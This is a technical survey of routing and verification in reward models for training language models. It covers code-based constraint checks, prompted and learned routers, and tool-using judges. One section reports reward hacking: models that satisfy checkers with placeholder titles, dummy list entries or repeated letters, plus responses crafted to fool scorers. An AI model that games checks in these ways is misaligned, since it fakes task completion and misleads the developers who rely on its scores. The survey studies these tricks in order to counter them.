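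Both improvements are partly due to the test's design. The inversion measure uses the same checkers that produce the code score, so it can show only that the reward agrees with the checkers, not that the checkers are right. Any score that stays constant between runs would also dilute the random variation in the other two scores, which by itself should reduce sign flips. Still, without the code score, a rubric and a strong judge often fail to rank the most compliant response first.

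The gain was much smaller on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, where adding code checks raised the overall score from 84.7% to 85.1%. The precise-instruction score rose from 68.3% to 71.0%, while scores in the other five categories barely changed. Because the overall score averages all six categories, a 2.7-point gain in one adds less than half a point. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a weaker judge, the precise-instruction score rose from 44.2% to 53.8%, and the overall score from 76.5% to 78.1%. Code checks therefore help most when the judge is weak and the prompt contains something to count.

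Even 71.0% is well below what the benchmark's own checking programs would achieve. The likely reason is that the extractor often missed the constraint or found no permitted type for it, or that the generated checker tested something else. Weighting is unlikely to be the main reason. When a prompt has one checkable constraint, a response that breaks it loses a full point out of three, so it can win only if its rubric score and overall grade are higher by more than a point combined.

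The code score also helped in training. In a controlled comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, adding it to the other two scores raised the IFEval result from 65.7% to 69.2%.

### Passing the checks without doing the task

A response can satisfy every checker and still be useless. Guo and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like <<title>>. A checker that looks for the brackets will accept the literal text "<<title>>", even though it isn't a real title. Other tricks include filling a list with dummy entries and repeating one letter to reach a required length.

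When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a Tülu 3 model on code checks alone, its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, but its AlpacaEval score for general chat quality fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They observed that models trained this way tend to put the constraint before the task. For example, when asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, such a model may avoid repetition but write a worse recipe. They suggest adding a preference reward to counter this tendency, and a routed system already has one in its base reward model.

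Guo and colleagues instead added IntentCheck, a separate check in which a language model judges whether the response does what the user actually wanted. A response earns the reward only if it passes this check and the others. To measure the effect, they wrote trap prompts that invite known tricks and counted how often the trained model used one. With scripts as the only reward, the rate peaked at 66%. In the main comparison, IntentCheck cut it from 14.5% to 7.6%.

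A model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high rate of tricks, so IFEval alone would not have revealed the problem. Guo and colleagues kept the trap prompts out of the reward because a model trained against them could learn to avoid the known tricks and find others.

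## Choosing checks with a prompted or rule-based router

A system with both a factuality module and a constraint module needs a router to choose which of them to run for each prompt. The router can be an existing language model with a suitable prompt, or a rule that follows labels in the data or tags in a grading rubric. Neither option requires training a router on examples, which takes more work, so it makes sense to try them first.

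### A router that reads only the prompt

RewardAgent's router calls a language model once, giving it the user's request and a list of the two available checks, each with a name, a short description and an identifying letter. The model must reply with only the letters of the checks that the request needs.

The model chooses checks based on their descriptions in the prompt. Peng and colleagues instruct it to choose the constraint check (A) if the request places any additional requirement on the output, such as length, keywords, format or order, and the factuality check (B) if a response might contain claims about facts or world knowledge. The model has to predict the latter from the request, because it is not given any responses.

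For the Qomolangma request, the model should reply with both letters, and the program then runs both modules. Other requests should lead to other combinations:

| Request | Constraint check | Factuality check |
|---|---|---|
| Biography of Qomolangma in at most 100 words | yes | yes |
| Who first climbed Qomolangma? | no | yes |
| A poem about snow in exactly 14 lines | yes | no |
| Suggest a name for my cat | no | no |

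For the cat's name, no module runs, so RewardAgent falls back to ArmoRM's score alone. The same thing could happen if the router replies in the wrong format, because the program would find no letters in the reply. Asking the router to write "none" when no check applies would let the program tell the two cases apart and retry the faulty reply.

Both descriptions are too broad. "Any additional requirement" includes soft constraints, so a request for a friendly birthday message might trigger the constraint check, although the module tests only hard constraints. There would then be nothing to test and no scores to average. The builder has to plan for this case, for example by dropping the module's term for every response.

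The factuality description is even broader because almost any response might contain a claim about the world. Even a packing list for Nepal implies something about the weather there. A cautious model could select the check for nearly every request, so the router would save little computation. A narrower description might limit the check to requests whose main purpose is to get information that a reference work could confirm.

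This kind of router takes little compute because one call serves all 32 candidates in best-of-n sampling. It is also easy to extend, since a new module needs only a new description. But as the list of modules grows, their descriptions are more likely to overlap.

### Questions about each response

Findeis and colleagues built the Evaluation Agent, which compares two responses using up to three tools: the fact checker based on SAFE, a tool that runs and tests code, and a tool that checks mathematics by running calculations. To choose among them, a language model reads each response separately, with the user's prompt as context, and fills in a form.

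The code tool adds one question to the form, whether running code might help. The mathematics tool also adds one, whether the text involves calculations that deserve careful checking. The fact checker adds five:

- Does the text contain facts that a web search could check?
- Could the text come from a wiki page?
- Is it a solution to a mathematics problem?
- Does it give a word count?
- On a scale from 0 to 5, how likely is a web search to help identify the better response?

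The questions about mathematics and word counts cover cases where a search is unlikely to help. Ordinary code then uses the answers to decide whether to run each tool. The mathematics tool runs if the answer to its one question is "yes". A developer who finds a wrong decision can see which answer caused it, and can often fix the rule without changing the prompt. RewardAgent's router returns only letters, so the developer has less information for finding the cause of a wrong decision.

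In the Qomolangma example, both biographies read like encyclopedia entries, so the fact checker should run on both. But the Evaluation Agent has no tool for checking length. Unless the mathematics question happens to trigger a count, only the language model that makes the final decision could detect that response A is too long.

If the form selects tools for both responses, the system runs them and gives the results to this final model, which picks the better response. If it selects no tools for either response, the system returns the verdict of an ordinary language-model judge, such as the one behind AlpacaEval 2.0. This fallback handled 73.9% of a set of general chat and safety comparisons, for which the tools were not designed, but at most 2.2% of each of the three datasets that match the tools.

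When tools suit only one of the responses, the Evaluation Agent chooses between the ordinary judge and the tools at random, with equal probability. Suppose a user asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list. Response A contains a short program, and response B explains the method in words. If the agent chooses the tools, the final model gets a test report for A and nothing for B. A successful test may then give A an advantage over an equally correct explanation, while a failed test may let B win because it contained nothing to test.

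The coin toss can also make two evaluations of the same pair produce different winners, even if every language model gives the same answers both times. Running the code tool on both responses whenever it suits either one would remove this randomness. The tool would report that B has no code to run, and the final model could take that into account.

### Comparable scores or better-informed choices

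RewardAgent chooses checks once per prompt, so all responses go through the same ones and it doesn't need a coin toss. Using the same checks matters more when a system adds up scores than when it picks a winner directly.

Suppose two answers to "Tell me about the Himalayas" each get 0.5 from the base reward model. The first makes several factual claims, so a response-level router sends it to the fact checker, which adds 0.7. The second is vaguer and doesn't trigger the check. The totals are 1.2 and 0.5, so the first answer leads mostly because it was checked. If the fact checker subtracted points for errors instead, the vague answer would have the advantage. During reinforcement learning, the language model could then learn to avoid wording that triggers a check.

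A prompt-only router avoids this problem but can't anticipate everything a response will contain. A request for a wedding toast doesn't seem to need a fact check, but a response might include an invented quotation from Einstein. A question about organising a spreadsheet might get an answer that includes a program. A router that reads the responses can catch both.

One compromise is to read every response but make a single decision for the whole group, for instance by running a check on all the candidates if any one of them seems to need it. The weakness of this rule is that needless checks become more common as the group grows. If the router wrongly flags 5% of responses and its errors are independent, it will trigger a needless check for 10% of pairs and 81% of groups of 32. Errors on responses to the same prompt are probably correlated, which would lower the second figure, but it would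 still be far above 5%.

Running the check only when several candidates need it would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss an invented quotation that appears in only one response. A better option for best-of-n is to route on the prompt first, rank all 32 candidates, and then read only the top four or so. If any of these contains unexpected claims or code, the system can run the extra check on all of them. A false quotation in the 30th-ranked candidate doesn't matter much, because the user won't see it.

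### Routing by task metadata

Training data often come with labels that make a routing model unnecessary. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a paper from Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes a system for training language models on multi-step tasks with tools. Its reward router reads each task's metadata and sends the model's attempt to rule-based checks, to a language model with a rubric, or to both. The rules check the format and compare the answer with a reference. The rubrics cover what is hard to check by direct matching, such as whether the model followed the right procedure.

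Developers of large language models often divide their training data in a similar way. They may send code to unit tests, science questions to a model that compares the answer with a reference, and creative writing to a preference reward model. Choosing checks this way takes almost no computation, and all attempts at a task get the same checks. The choice can only be as detailed as the labels, though. A prompt labeled "translation" may also set a 50-word limit, which a system that routes by task type alone would not check. Requests from users of a live chatbot usually have no labels.

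When a rule-based check fails to run, AgentOmnia uses a language-model judge to evaluate the attempt instead. Every attempt therefore gets a reward, and this is less harsh than the system of Weng and colleagues, which counts a constraint as violated if its checker keeps crashing. However, the fallback can apply different standards to attempts at the same task. For example, a rule might evaluate six of eight attempts and crash on the other two. If the judge is more lenient than the rule, a wrong answer among those two could get the same reward as a correct one.

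Whether to call a judge after a crash also depends on the cause. If the rule can't read a response because it is badly formatted, calling a judge gives the model a second chance because of its own mistake. A builder could count such responses as failures and use the judge only for faults in the checker, such as a timeout or a missing software library. In those cases, having the judge score all eight attempts would keep the rewards comparable.

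The fallback also runs only when a rule crashes. An exact-match rule might reject "8,849 metres" because the reference answer is "8849 m". The rule would run without an error, so the response would never be sent to the judge.

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-assigned rewards with a router that runs on GPT-5. The router receives the prompt, a response and a reference answer, and picks one scoring tool from a library. If none is suitable, it requests a new one. An agent then either searches Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, for a reward model of up to 10 billion parameters, or writes a checker in Python. The system tests new code before adding it to the library. For a new reward model, it checks the tool's description against the original documentation.

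On RewardBench 2, routing each prompt to a suitable reward model gave 90.4% accuracy, against 87.2% for the best single model and 87.4% for combining models' scores. Routing works only if the same model scores every response to a prompt, because reward models can use entirely different scales. RLAR's router takes both the prompt and the response as input, so it could pick different models for responses to the same prompt unless the builder limits it to one choice per prompt.

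For the hand-assigned version, Feng and colleagues used exact matching for mathematics, unit tests for code, a Skywork reward model for chat, and a mix of text overlap and a reward model for translation. They trained two language models with each method. Qwen3-8B's average score across the test benchmarks rose from 29.1 to 44.4 with the hand-assigned rewards and to about 47 with RLAR. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 37.8 to 33.6 with the hand-assigned rewards and rose to 41.7 with RLAR.

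The Llama result is hard to attribute to routing. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.5% to 42.4%, even though the hand-assigned reward for mathematics tested directly for the right answer. Something else probably went wrong in that training run. The Qwen result seems a better guide. With Qwen, the GPT-5 router was only slightly better than a fixed assignment. A fixed assignment is a sensible starting point for training data with reliable labels.

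### Routing each criterion

Different parts of a response can need different checks, so Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, route each rubric criterion separately. They train a model to answer questions about images. Before training, several strong language models write a rubric for each question, in which each criterion has either a tag naming a verifier or no tag.

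If a criterion has a tag, a language model extracts a value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct value. Otherwise, a language model judges whether the response meets the criterion. Suppose a photo shows a station clock, and the user asks what time it is and how to tell. The criterion "gives the time as 10:15" would go to the time verifier, where a language model would turn "quarter past ten" into 10:15 and the program would confirm the match. The criterion "explains the positions of the hands" would go to the language model judge.

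The verifiers cover text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and points or boxes in an image. When the language models write a rubric, they receive only the verifiers that suit the task. For a task about reading text in an image, for example, they get the text verifier.

This restriction is meant to prevent program checks that only repeat the extractor's judgement. Suppose a criterion requires the response to state that a man is wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle. If the extractor returned "true" or "false" and the program checked for "true", the extractor would already have made the whole judgement. Yu and colleagues require the program to check a value found in the response, such as a time or a position, and never the extractor's verdict.

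They also hide the correct value from the extractor, which might otherwise copy it instead of reading the response. Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, so they can't work out the answer themselves and credit the response with it.

In the data used to train the scoring model, 61% of criteria had a verifier, and 85% of questions had at least one such criterion. Many questions combined criteria with and without verifiers, so routing whole questions would have been a poor fit.

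The scoring model handles the whole rubric in one output, and it didn't always follow the tags. It selected the right path and verifier 82% of the time before training and 100% after. A builder who doesn't want to train a model could have ordinary code read each tag and make a separate call to the extractor or the judge. This would require more calls but would rule out this kind of error.

Yu and colleagues tested the trained scoring model with and without the verifiers on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about the same, at 95.0% with the verifiers and 95.3% without them. But without the verifiers, the model gave undeserved credit more often. The rate rose from 11.5% to 15.1% for responses that discussed the problem without giving a final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% for responses designed to fool the scoring model. A test on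 ordinary responses alone would have suggested that the verifiers were unnecessary, but a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to produce the kinds of bad responses that earn undeserved credit.

Criterion-level routing keeps scores comparable because the rubric is written before any response is generated. IFDecorator takes a similar approach, sending hard constraints to scripts and soft ones to checklists. The drawback is that every prompt needs its own rubric, with correct values for the verifiable criteria. Writing these rubrics is practical for a fixed set of training prompts, which a developer uses many times, but less so for live requests.

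### Giving the judge tools without a router

A simpler design gives the judge the tools and lets it decide when to use them. Findeis and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, which could search the web and run code. They used two judging prompts, a minimal one and the more elaborate ArenaHard prompt, on four datasets covering long factual answers, mathematics, code and general comparisons.

Tool access didn't notably improve the results on any of them, and sometimes the results were worse. With the ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o also often didn't follow the required output format when it had tools, so the program couldn't read its verdict. This happened most on the factual answers and the general comparisons. Findeis and colleagues note that a better prompt might have reduced the problem.

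The Evaluation Agent gained much more from the same kind of tool. On pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, the ArenaHard judge picked the correct one 38% of the time without tools and 72% of the time with the Evaluation Agent. The judge did worse than guessing without tools, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that it may have favoured the wrong solutions because a GPT-4 model wrote them.

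The router can't have contributed much to this gain. It selected tools for 99.8% of the programming pairs, so a rule that always ran the code would have done about as well. The gain must have come mainly from the rest of the system, which ensures that the code tool runs, instructs it to write and run tests, and reaches the verdict in a separate step. A builder whose prompts all come from one field may need these parts but not a router.

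The router matters more when the prompts are mixed. Findeis and colleagues recommend using a tool only where there is good reason to expect it to improve the verdict, because each added tool can otherwise worsen verdicts outside its own domain. For example, their system sometimes ran the fact checker on responses to harmful requests and then preferred the more accurate answer over a refusal. By this standard, RewardAgent's factuality description is too broad, because it covers any response that might contain a factual claim.

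They also tried versions that gave the language model more freedom to choose tools, but found them too unreliable to be useful. They expected that more capable models might change this.

### Whether newer models still need a router

Language models have become much better at using tools since GPT-4o came out in 2024. *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (2026) reports that language-model judges agreed with programmatic verifiers when they had the same tools. This suggests that newer judges can carry out such checks without a program dictating each step. But the tools all served one specialised field, so the judges didn't have to make harder decisions, such as whether a wedding toast needs a fact check. The paper also counts the tool calls the judges made beyond the minimum the programs needed, and these extra calls matter when scoring many responses.

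Developers can also train a judge to use tools. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one to use Python. *Skill-RM* has no separate router. Its reward model chooses which evidence to use by following the instructions in an agent skill, a reusable set of instructions for a particular kind of task. *Skill-RM* outperformed ordinary judges on reward benchmarks, in best-of-n selection and in reinforcement learning.

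*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that the information a judge receives matters more than the choice of judge. In the paper, giving a language-model judge the source material behind an output raised the share of errors it detected by 32 percentage points.

Irrelevant evidence can make a model less accurate. In a question-answering test from the same paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6% of questions correctly with no supporting material, 94.8% with all the relevant material and 20.4% with irrelevant material. The test measured question answering rather than judging, but it supports the advice to keep each tool's field narrow.

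Separate routers also remain in use. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that use tools, describes systems in which additional language models or sub-agents decide how to handle each case. Their continued use doesn't prove the routers are necessary, since developers may keep a component that a newer model has made redundant. A direct test would repeat the GPT-4o experiment with a current model, using the same tools with and without a router.

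For a single comparison with only a few tools, a strong current model can probably choose the checks itself, and a builder should try that before adding a router. With 32 candidate responses, there is reason to keep the router even if the judge can choose well. A judge that decides separately for each response may search for evidence on some and not others, which makes the scores harder to compare. A router avoids this by deciding once per prompt, which takes one short call.

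## Training a router from data

A router can also learn from records of which option was right on past examples. In the most developed work of this kind, routers choose between whole reward models, such as one strong on mathematics and one strong on chat, rather than between verification modules. Much of the method also applies to modules. A developer can run every reward model or module on labelled preference pairs, record which ones favour the better response, and train a small model to predict which will do so for new prompts.

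Routing to verification modules differs in how many the router may need to pick, though. Any reward model can score any response, so a router over reward models picks exactly one each time, and even a poor pick usually gives a sensible score. But a prompt may need several verification modules, like the one for the Qomolangma biography, or none, like the one about the cat's name. A method that always picks the single best option can't handle either case.

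### BayesianRouter's training before routing begins

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, built BayesianRouter to label preference pairs for DPO. For each pair, the router picks one of four small reward models to choose the better response, because running all four would quadruple the labelling work.

To collect training data, Wu and Lu ran all four models on 50,402 pairs whose better response was already known. They recorded a 1 when a model picked the better response and a 0 when it didn't. Suppose the two Qomolangma biographies were one of these pairs. A reward model P that picks the short, accurate response B would get a 1, and a reward model Q that picks the long, wrong response A would get a 0.

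The router has to predict these records from the text. An encoder, here a language model with only 135 million parameters, reads the prompt with each response in turn and produces two lists of numbers, $e_1$ and $e_2$. A small neural-network layer then combines them into one description of the pair:

$$h = \mathrm{MLP}\left([\,e_1 + e_2\,;\ |e_1 - e_2|\,]\right)$$

The sum and the absolute difference stay the same if the responses swap places, so their order can't affect the routing.

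Each reward model $n$ has its own list of learned weights, $E_n$, and its score for the pair is $s_n = h \cdot E_n$. The router picks the model with the highest score. Training uses two losses. The ranking loss applies whenever model $n$ was right about a pair and model $m$ was wrong:

$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = -\log \sigma(s_n - s_m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, comparing reward models instead of responses. If P scores 1.2 on the Qomolangma pair and Q scores 0.7, the loss is 0.47, and it falls as P's score rises further above Q's.

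The ranking loss ignores every pair on which all four models were right or all four were wrong. Wu and Lu therefore added a classification loss, which uses all the records. A separate set of weights gives each model a score $z_n$, and $\sigma(z_n)$ is the predicted probability that model $n$ is right. With $\delta_n$ as the recorded 1 or 0, the loss is:

$$L_{\mathrm{class}} = -\left[\delta_n \log \sigma(z_n) + (1-\delta_n)\log(1-\sigma(z_n))\right]$$

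Training minimises the ranking loss plus 0.2 times the classification loss. The classification scores only help to train the encoder and are not used for routing afterwards. Training without them lowered accuracy by about half a point.

### Updating the router while the language model trains

During DPO, the language model produces new responses that may not resemble the router's training data, so BayesianRouter keeps adjusting its weights. For each pair, it learns only about the reward model it picked, because the other three don't run. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, whose payout a gambler learns only by playing.

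BayesianRouter uses Thompson sampling to choose a reward model. It keeps a normal distribution over each model's weights rather than one fixed list, with mean $\mu_n$ and a covariance $\Sigma_n$ that describes how uncertain the weights are. For each pair, it draws weights $w_n$ from every model's distribution and picks the model with the highest $h \cdot w_n$. A model with a slightly lower mean score still gets picked sometimes, and more often when its weights are uncertain.

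The picked model's label then goes into DPO, which produces a feedback value $\hat r$ between 0 and 1. With noise variance $v$, the update over the pairs assigned to that model is:

$$\Sigma_n' = \left(\Sigma_n^{-1} + \frac{1}{v}\sum_i h_i h_i^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

$$\mu_n' = \Sigma_n'\left(\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n + \frac{1}{v}\sum_i \hat r_i h_i\right)$$

The starting mean is the list of weights $E_n$ from the earlier training. Wu and Lu set the starting variance to 0.02 and the noise variance to 1.

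For example, suppose there is a single feature, $h = 1$, and P starts with a mean of 0.60 and Q with 0.50. Each draw has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so Q gets the higher draw about 31% of the time. If Q is picked and receives perfect feedback of 1, its variance becomes $1/(50+1) = 0.0196$ and its mean becomes $(50 \times 0.50 + 1)/51 = 0.51$. Q would need 13 perfect results in a row to overtake P's starting mean. Without the earlier training, Wu and Lu start from a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and one perfect result would move the mean to 0.5. The learned weights therefore count the same as 50 observations in this example.

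The ranking loss uses only differences between scores, so the learned scores have no fixed scale, while the feedback always lies between 0 and 1. If a model starts with a score of 3, even perfect feedback lowers that score, and the router may drift towards models it has rarely tried. A new implementation could prevent this by rescaling the learned scores to the range of the feedback.

### How often the router picks a correct model

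Wu and Lu tested the router before any online updates. The familiar data came from the test split of HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset whose training split the router had learned from. The unfamiliar data came from RewardBench 2. The table shows how often the selected reward model picked the better response. The best single model differs from row to row.

| Test data | Best single model | Random choice | Learned router |
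|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 90.3 |
| RewardBench 2, all pairs | 87.7 | 84.5 | 87.9 |
| Factuality | 84.3 | 79.9 | 84.9 |
| Precise instructions | 70.9 | 66.0 | 65.6 |
| Mathematics | 90.1 | 82.8 | 86.8 |
| Safety | 97.6 | 92.8 | 96.2 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 95.7 | 87.8 | 92.1 |

On familiar data, the router scored nearly nine points higher than the best of the four individual models. On RewardBench 2, it gained 0.3 points, or eight pairs out of 2,939, so using the best model for everything would have worked about as well.

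The router did slightly worse than random choice on precise instructions. The published percentages fit a set of 282 pairs, which makes the difference a single pair. The router trailed the best single model by 15 pairs, which is a more informative gap. It had evidently not learned which reward model to trust when a prompt contains a constraint such as a forbidden letter. A larger encoder, with 500 million parameters, raised the score on precise instructions only to 66.3%.

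A much simpler router, which sent each of the five categories to its best model, would have done better. Its overall score would be 89.6%, based on the pair counts implied by the percentages. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it uses the test answers to choose the models. Still, it suggests that the main difficulty was recognising the type of task in unfamiliar text, and it agrees with the RLAR result that a fixed assignment can come close to a more elaborate router.

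All these figures are higher than they would be in use. Wu and Lu kept only the pairs that at least one of the four models got right, so a perfect router would score 100%. The filter makes sense for judging the router, since no choice could have helped on the pairs it removed. But such pairs still occur in practice, and the system labels all of them wrongly. The filter also hides the cases from which a developer could see the need for another reward model or a verification module.

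### LASER's choice of one model per batch

An earlier system, *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), learns only during training, whereas BayesianRouter also has a stage that learns from correctness records. *LASeR* used four reward models, each with 7 billion parameters, and picked one for each batch of 16 prompts. Switching models less often saves time loading them onto the graphics processors.

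LASER averages the encoded prompts in a batch into one list of numbers, $c$, and picks the reward model with the highest value of:

$$c^{\top}\theta_n + \alpha\sqrt{c^{\top}A_n^{-1}c}$$

The first term uses past batches to estimate the feedback that model $n$ will get on such a batch. The second is an uncertainty bonus, scaled by $\alpha$, that shrinks as the model is used on similar batches. This method, called LinUCB, always makes the same choice given the same information, whereas Thompson sampling chooses partly at random.

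Wu and Lu report that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches. Nguyen and colleagues found more variation with LASER, which used a Qwen reward model about half the time on mathematics prompts from real chatbot users. On creative writing, it used two other models about 20% more often than the Qwen model.

Both accounts may be right, because Nguyen and colleagues filled each of these batches with prompts from a single category. The average of 16 mathematics prompts should differ considerably from the average of 16 story requests. If every batch contains a mixture, the averages will be similar and LinUCB will have little basis for changing its choice. Wu and Lu also suggest that similar inputs are a cause, along with the small number of observations per model.

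With LASER, Llama-3-8B averaged 76.3% on three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 74.9% using the reward model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard and 74.7% choosing reward models at random. But a simpler bandit method that ignores the prompts averaged 76.4%, so the gain can't have come mainly from matching prompts to reward models. Nguyen and colleagues trained on each benchmark separately, so it probably came from learning which reward models suited each benchmark as a whole.

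They also trained an ordinary classifier as a router, and it did no better than random choice, at 74.6%. Its labels may be part of the reason. Each of about 2,400 training pairs was labeled with the reward model that scored the better response above the other by the largest margin. Some reward models give larger margins than others on every pair, so the labels may partly have reflected which model had the widest scale. BayesianRouter's 1s and 0s avoid this problem, and they also let the developer mark several models as right on the same pair.

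### Whether the online feedback measures correctness

Nobody labels the new responses during training, so both systems need some other sign that a reward model chose well. They use the DPO loss with its sign reversed. For each pair, this loss is:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

Here $m$ measures how much further the language model has shifted from its reference copy towards the labelled winner than towards the loser, and $\beta$ is a constant that Wu and Lu set to 1. They subtract each pair's loss from the batch average and rescale the result to between 0 and 1, so a low loss gives the reward model good feedback.

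The loss is low when the label matches the preference the language model has already learned. Suppose the model has shifted towards the long Qomolangma biography, A, by $m = 1$. If reward model Q wrongly picks A, the loss is 0.31. If P correctly picks B, $m$ is −1 and the loss is 1.31. The update would then favour Q because it makes the same error as the language model. Before the language model has moved away from its reference copy, $m$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for either label, so the feedback carries no information.

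Nguyen and colleagues defend the loss as a measure of how clear and consistent a reward model's labels are. Contradictory labels are hard to fit, so a reward model that labels at random should get poor feedback. They also found that, before this training, Llama-3-8B usually gave the better response in a pair a slightly higher probability, so a label's agreement with Llama-3-8B is weak evidence that the label is correct. The argument doesn't cover a reward model that is consistently wrong, such as one that always prefers the longer response, because its labels are also very easy to fit.

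In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the loss with the true accuracy of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The average on the reasoning benchmarks fell from 76.3% to 73.9%, even though the replacement uses the correct answers. This is probably because many pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones. The difference is then 0 whichever reward model made the choice, so these pairs don't help the router learn which model to pick.

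Wu and Lu tested the loss more directly by replaying the 2,939 RewardBench 2 pairs as if they were new training data. The percentages show how often the selected reward model was right during the run:

| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.5 |
| LASER | 85.5 |
| Online updates only | 85.7 |
| Best single model | 87.7 |
| Earlier training only | 87.9 |
| Earlier training and online updates | 88.2 |

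The online feedback helped somewhat, but by itself it wasn't enough for the router to find the best single model. Adding it to the earlier training raised accuracy by 0.3 points, or nine pairs. Almost all of BayesianRouter's accuracy here comes from the correctness records.

Another version ran all four reward models on each pair and gave the selected one a 1 if its loss was no higher than the average, and a 0 otherwise. With no earlier training, this reached 87.7%. A label can favour only one of two responses, so unless all four reward models agreed with each other, the score in effect showed whether the selected model agreed with the language model in training. This signal was enough to match the best single model on these pairs, but it needs four times as many reward-model calls, which defeats the purpose of routing.

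In full training runs, BayesianRouter narrowly beat every alternative that Wu and Lu tried. The model trained with it won 63.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the starting model, versus 61.9% for the best single reward model and 60.5% for LASER. It also solved 75.7% of GSM8K problems, versus 74.5% for the best single reward model, a difference of about 15 problems.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that the feedback could favour a reward model built on the same base model as the language model in training, because the two may share preferences. The problem would probably be worse for verification modules. A fact check is most valuable when the language model confidently prefers a false answer, but a correct label then produces a high loss, so a router trained on this feedback could learn to skip the check in those cases. Updating a module router on a regular supply of newly labelled pairs would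 be safer.

### Judges that learn to choose their own tools

A developer can train the judge to pick its own checks instead of training a separate router. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Themis, built from a 7-billion-parameter language model and seven tools, including a calculator, a translator and Google search. Themis writes down whether it needs a tool, calls it if so, reads the result and explains its reasoning. A final layer turns all of this into a score.

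Themis is trained with the usual loss for preference pairs and a loss for imitating written examples of tool use. GPT-4 wrote most of these examples, including the choice of tool, and people ran the tools. Li and colleagues mixed in examples without tools to teach Themis when not to call one. On their own test set, Themis picked the better answer 93.3% of the time, against 75.6% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. The gain was largest on translation, where accuracy rose from 33.7% to 90.9%. On questions that used Google search, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 64.9%.

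The test set came from the same process as the training data, and its questions were grouped by the tool that suited them. Findeis and colleagues later ran Themis on long factual answers, mathematics, code and general chat. It agreed with the correct labels only 48.0% to 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. They caution that Themis's code tool relies on ready-made unit tests, which their data lacked, and that they may have set it up incorrectly. But missing unit tests wouldn't explain the failure on factual answers, so the original gains probably depended heavily on questions like those in training.

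Reinforcement learning lets a judge try different tools instead of copying examples. In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge answers about images and documents. The model can zoom in on part of an image, fetch pages from a document, or run any of 19 checks for constraints such as word counts. It can also call several tools in turn, or none, which a router limited to one choice can't do.

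After some initial training on written examples, the reward has two stages. In the first, the judge earns a reward for using the correct format and another for attempting a tool call, whether or not its verdict is right. In the second, the reward depends on the verdict:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong verdict, tool attempted | format + attempt |
| Right verdict, no successful tool call | format + accuracy |
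| Right verdict, successful tool call | format + accuracy + tool bonus |

Before training, tools lowered the model's accuracy from 46.1% to 44.3% on Ding and colleagues' benchmark and from 75.4% to 50.3% on a test of fine visual detail. After training, tools raised its benchmark score from 59.2% to 64.6%. Most of the overall gain on the benchmark, about 13 of 18.5 points, came from training making the model a better judge even without tools.

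Ding and colleagues also compared their two-stage reward with two simpler ones. When they rewarded only accuracy and format, the judge made about 0.7 tool calls per case and had the lowest accuracy, 77.5%. With a fixed bonus for any tool call, it made about 1.15 calls and reached 78.5%. The two-stage reward gave the highest accuracy with about 1.12 calls. They take this as evidence that the two-stage reward prevents overuse, but 1.12 is hardly different from 1.15. The comparison better supports rewarding tool use in some form, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that OpenReward stopped searching when its tool bonus was removed.

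A judge without external tools can also learn to choose its method of judging. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) instruct their reward model to classify each task as "reasoning" or "chat" before it compares the responses. For a reasoning task, the model solves the problem itself and uses its solution as a reference. For a chat task, it writes a weighted rubric and grades both responses against it.

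RM-R1's classification step acts as a small router inside the judge, but training never scores the classification directly. RM-R1 first imitates examples written by stronger models. In reinforcement learning, it gets +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one, so a bad classification lowers the reward only when it leads to a wrong verdict. The categories also overlap for factual questions. The instructions put tasks that require domain knowledge under reasoning and factual conversation under chat, so "Who first climbed Qomolangma?" could fit either category, and neither route would look up the answer.

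### How to train a router over verification modules

None of these systems trains a separate router to select a set of verification modules, but BayesianRouter's correctness records suggest a way to do it. The method below is inferred from that work and has not been tested.

The developer would run the base reward model and every module on a collection of labelled preference pairs and store the results. For each possible set of modules, the judger could then combine the stored results and show whether that set leads to the right verdict. With a fact check and a constraint check there are four sets, and the records might look like this:

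| Prompt | Base model alone | With fact check | With constraint check | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography of Qomolangma in at most 100 words | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Who first climbed Qomolangma? | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Suggest a name for my cat | right | wrong | right | wrong |

The training label for each prompt would be the smallest set of modules that achieves the highest accuracy. The label would be the fact check alone for the question about the first ascent, and no modules for the cat's name, where the fact check only added noise.

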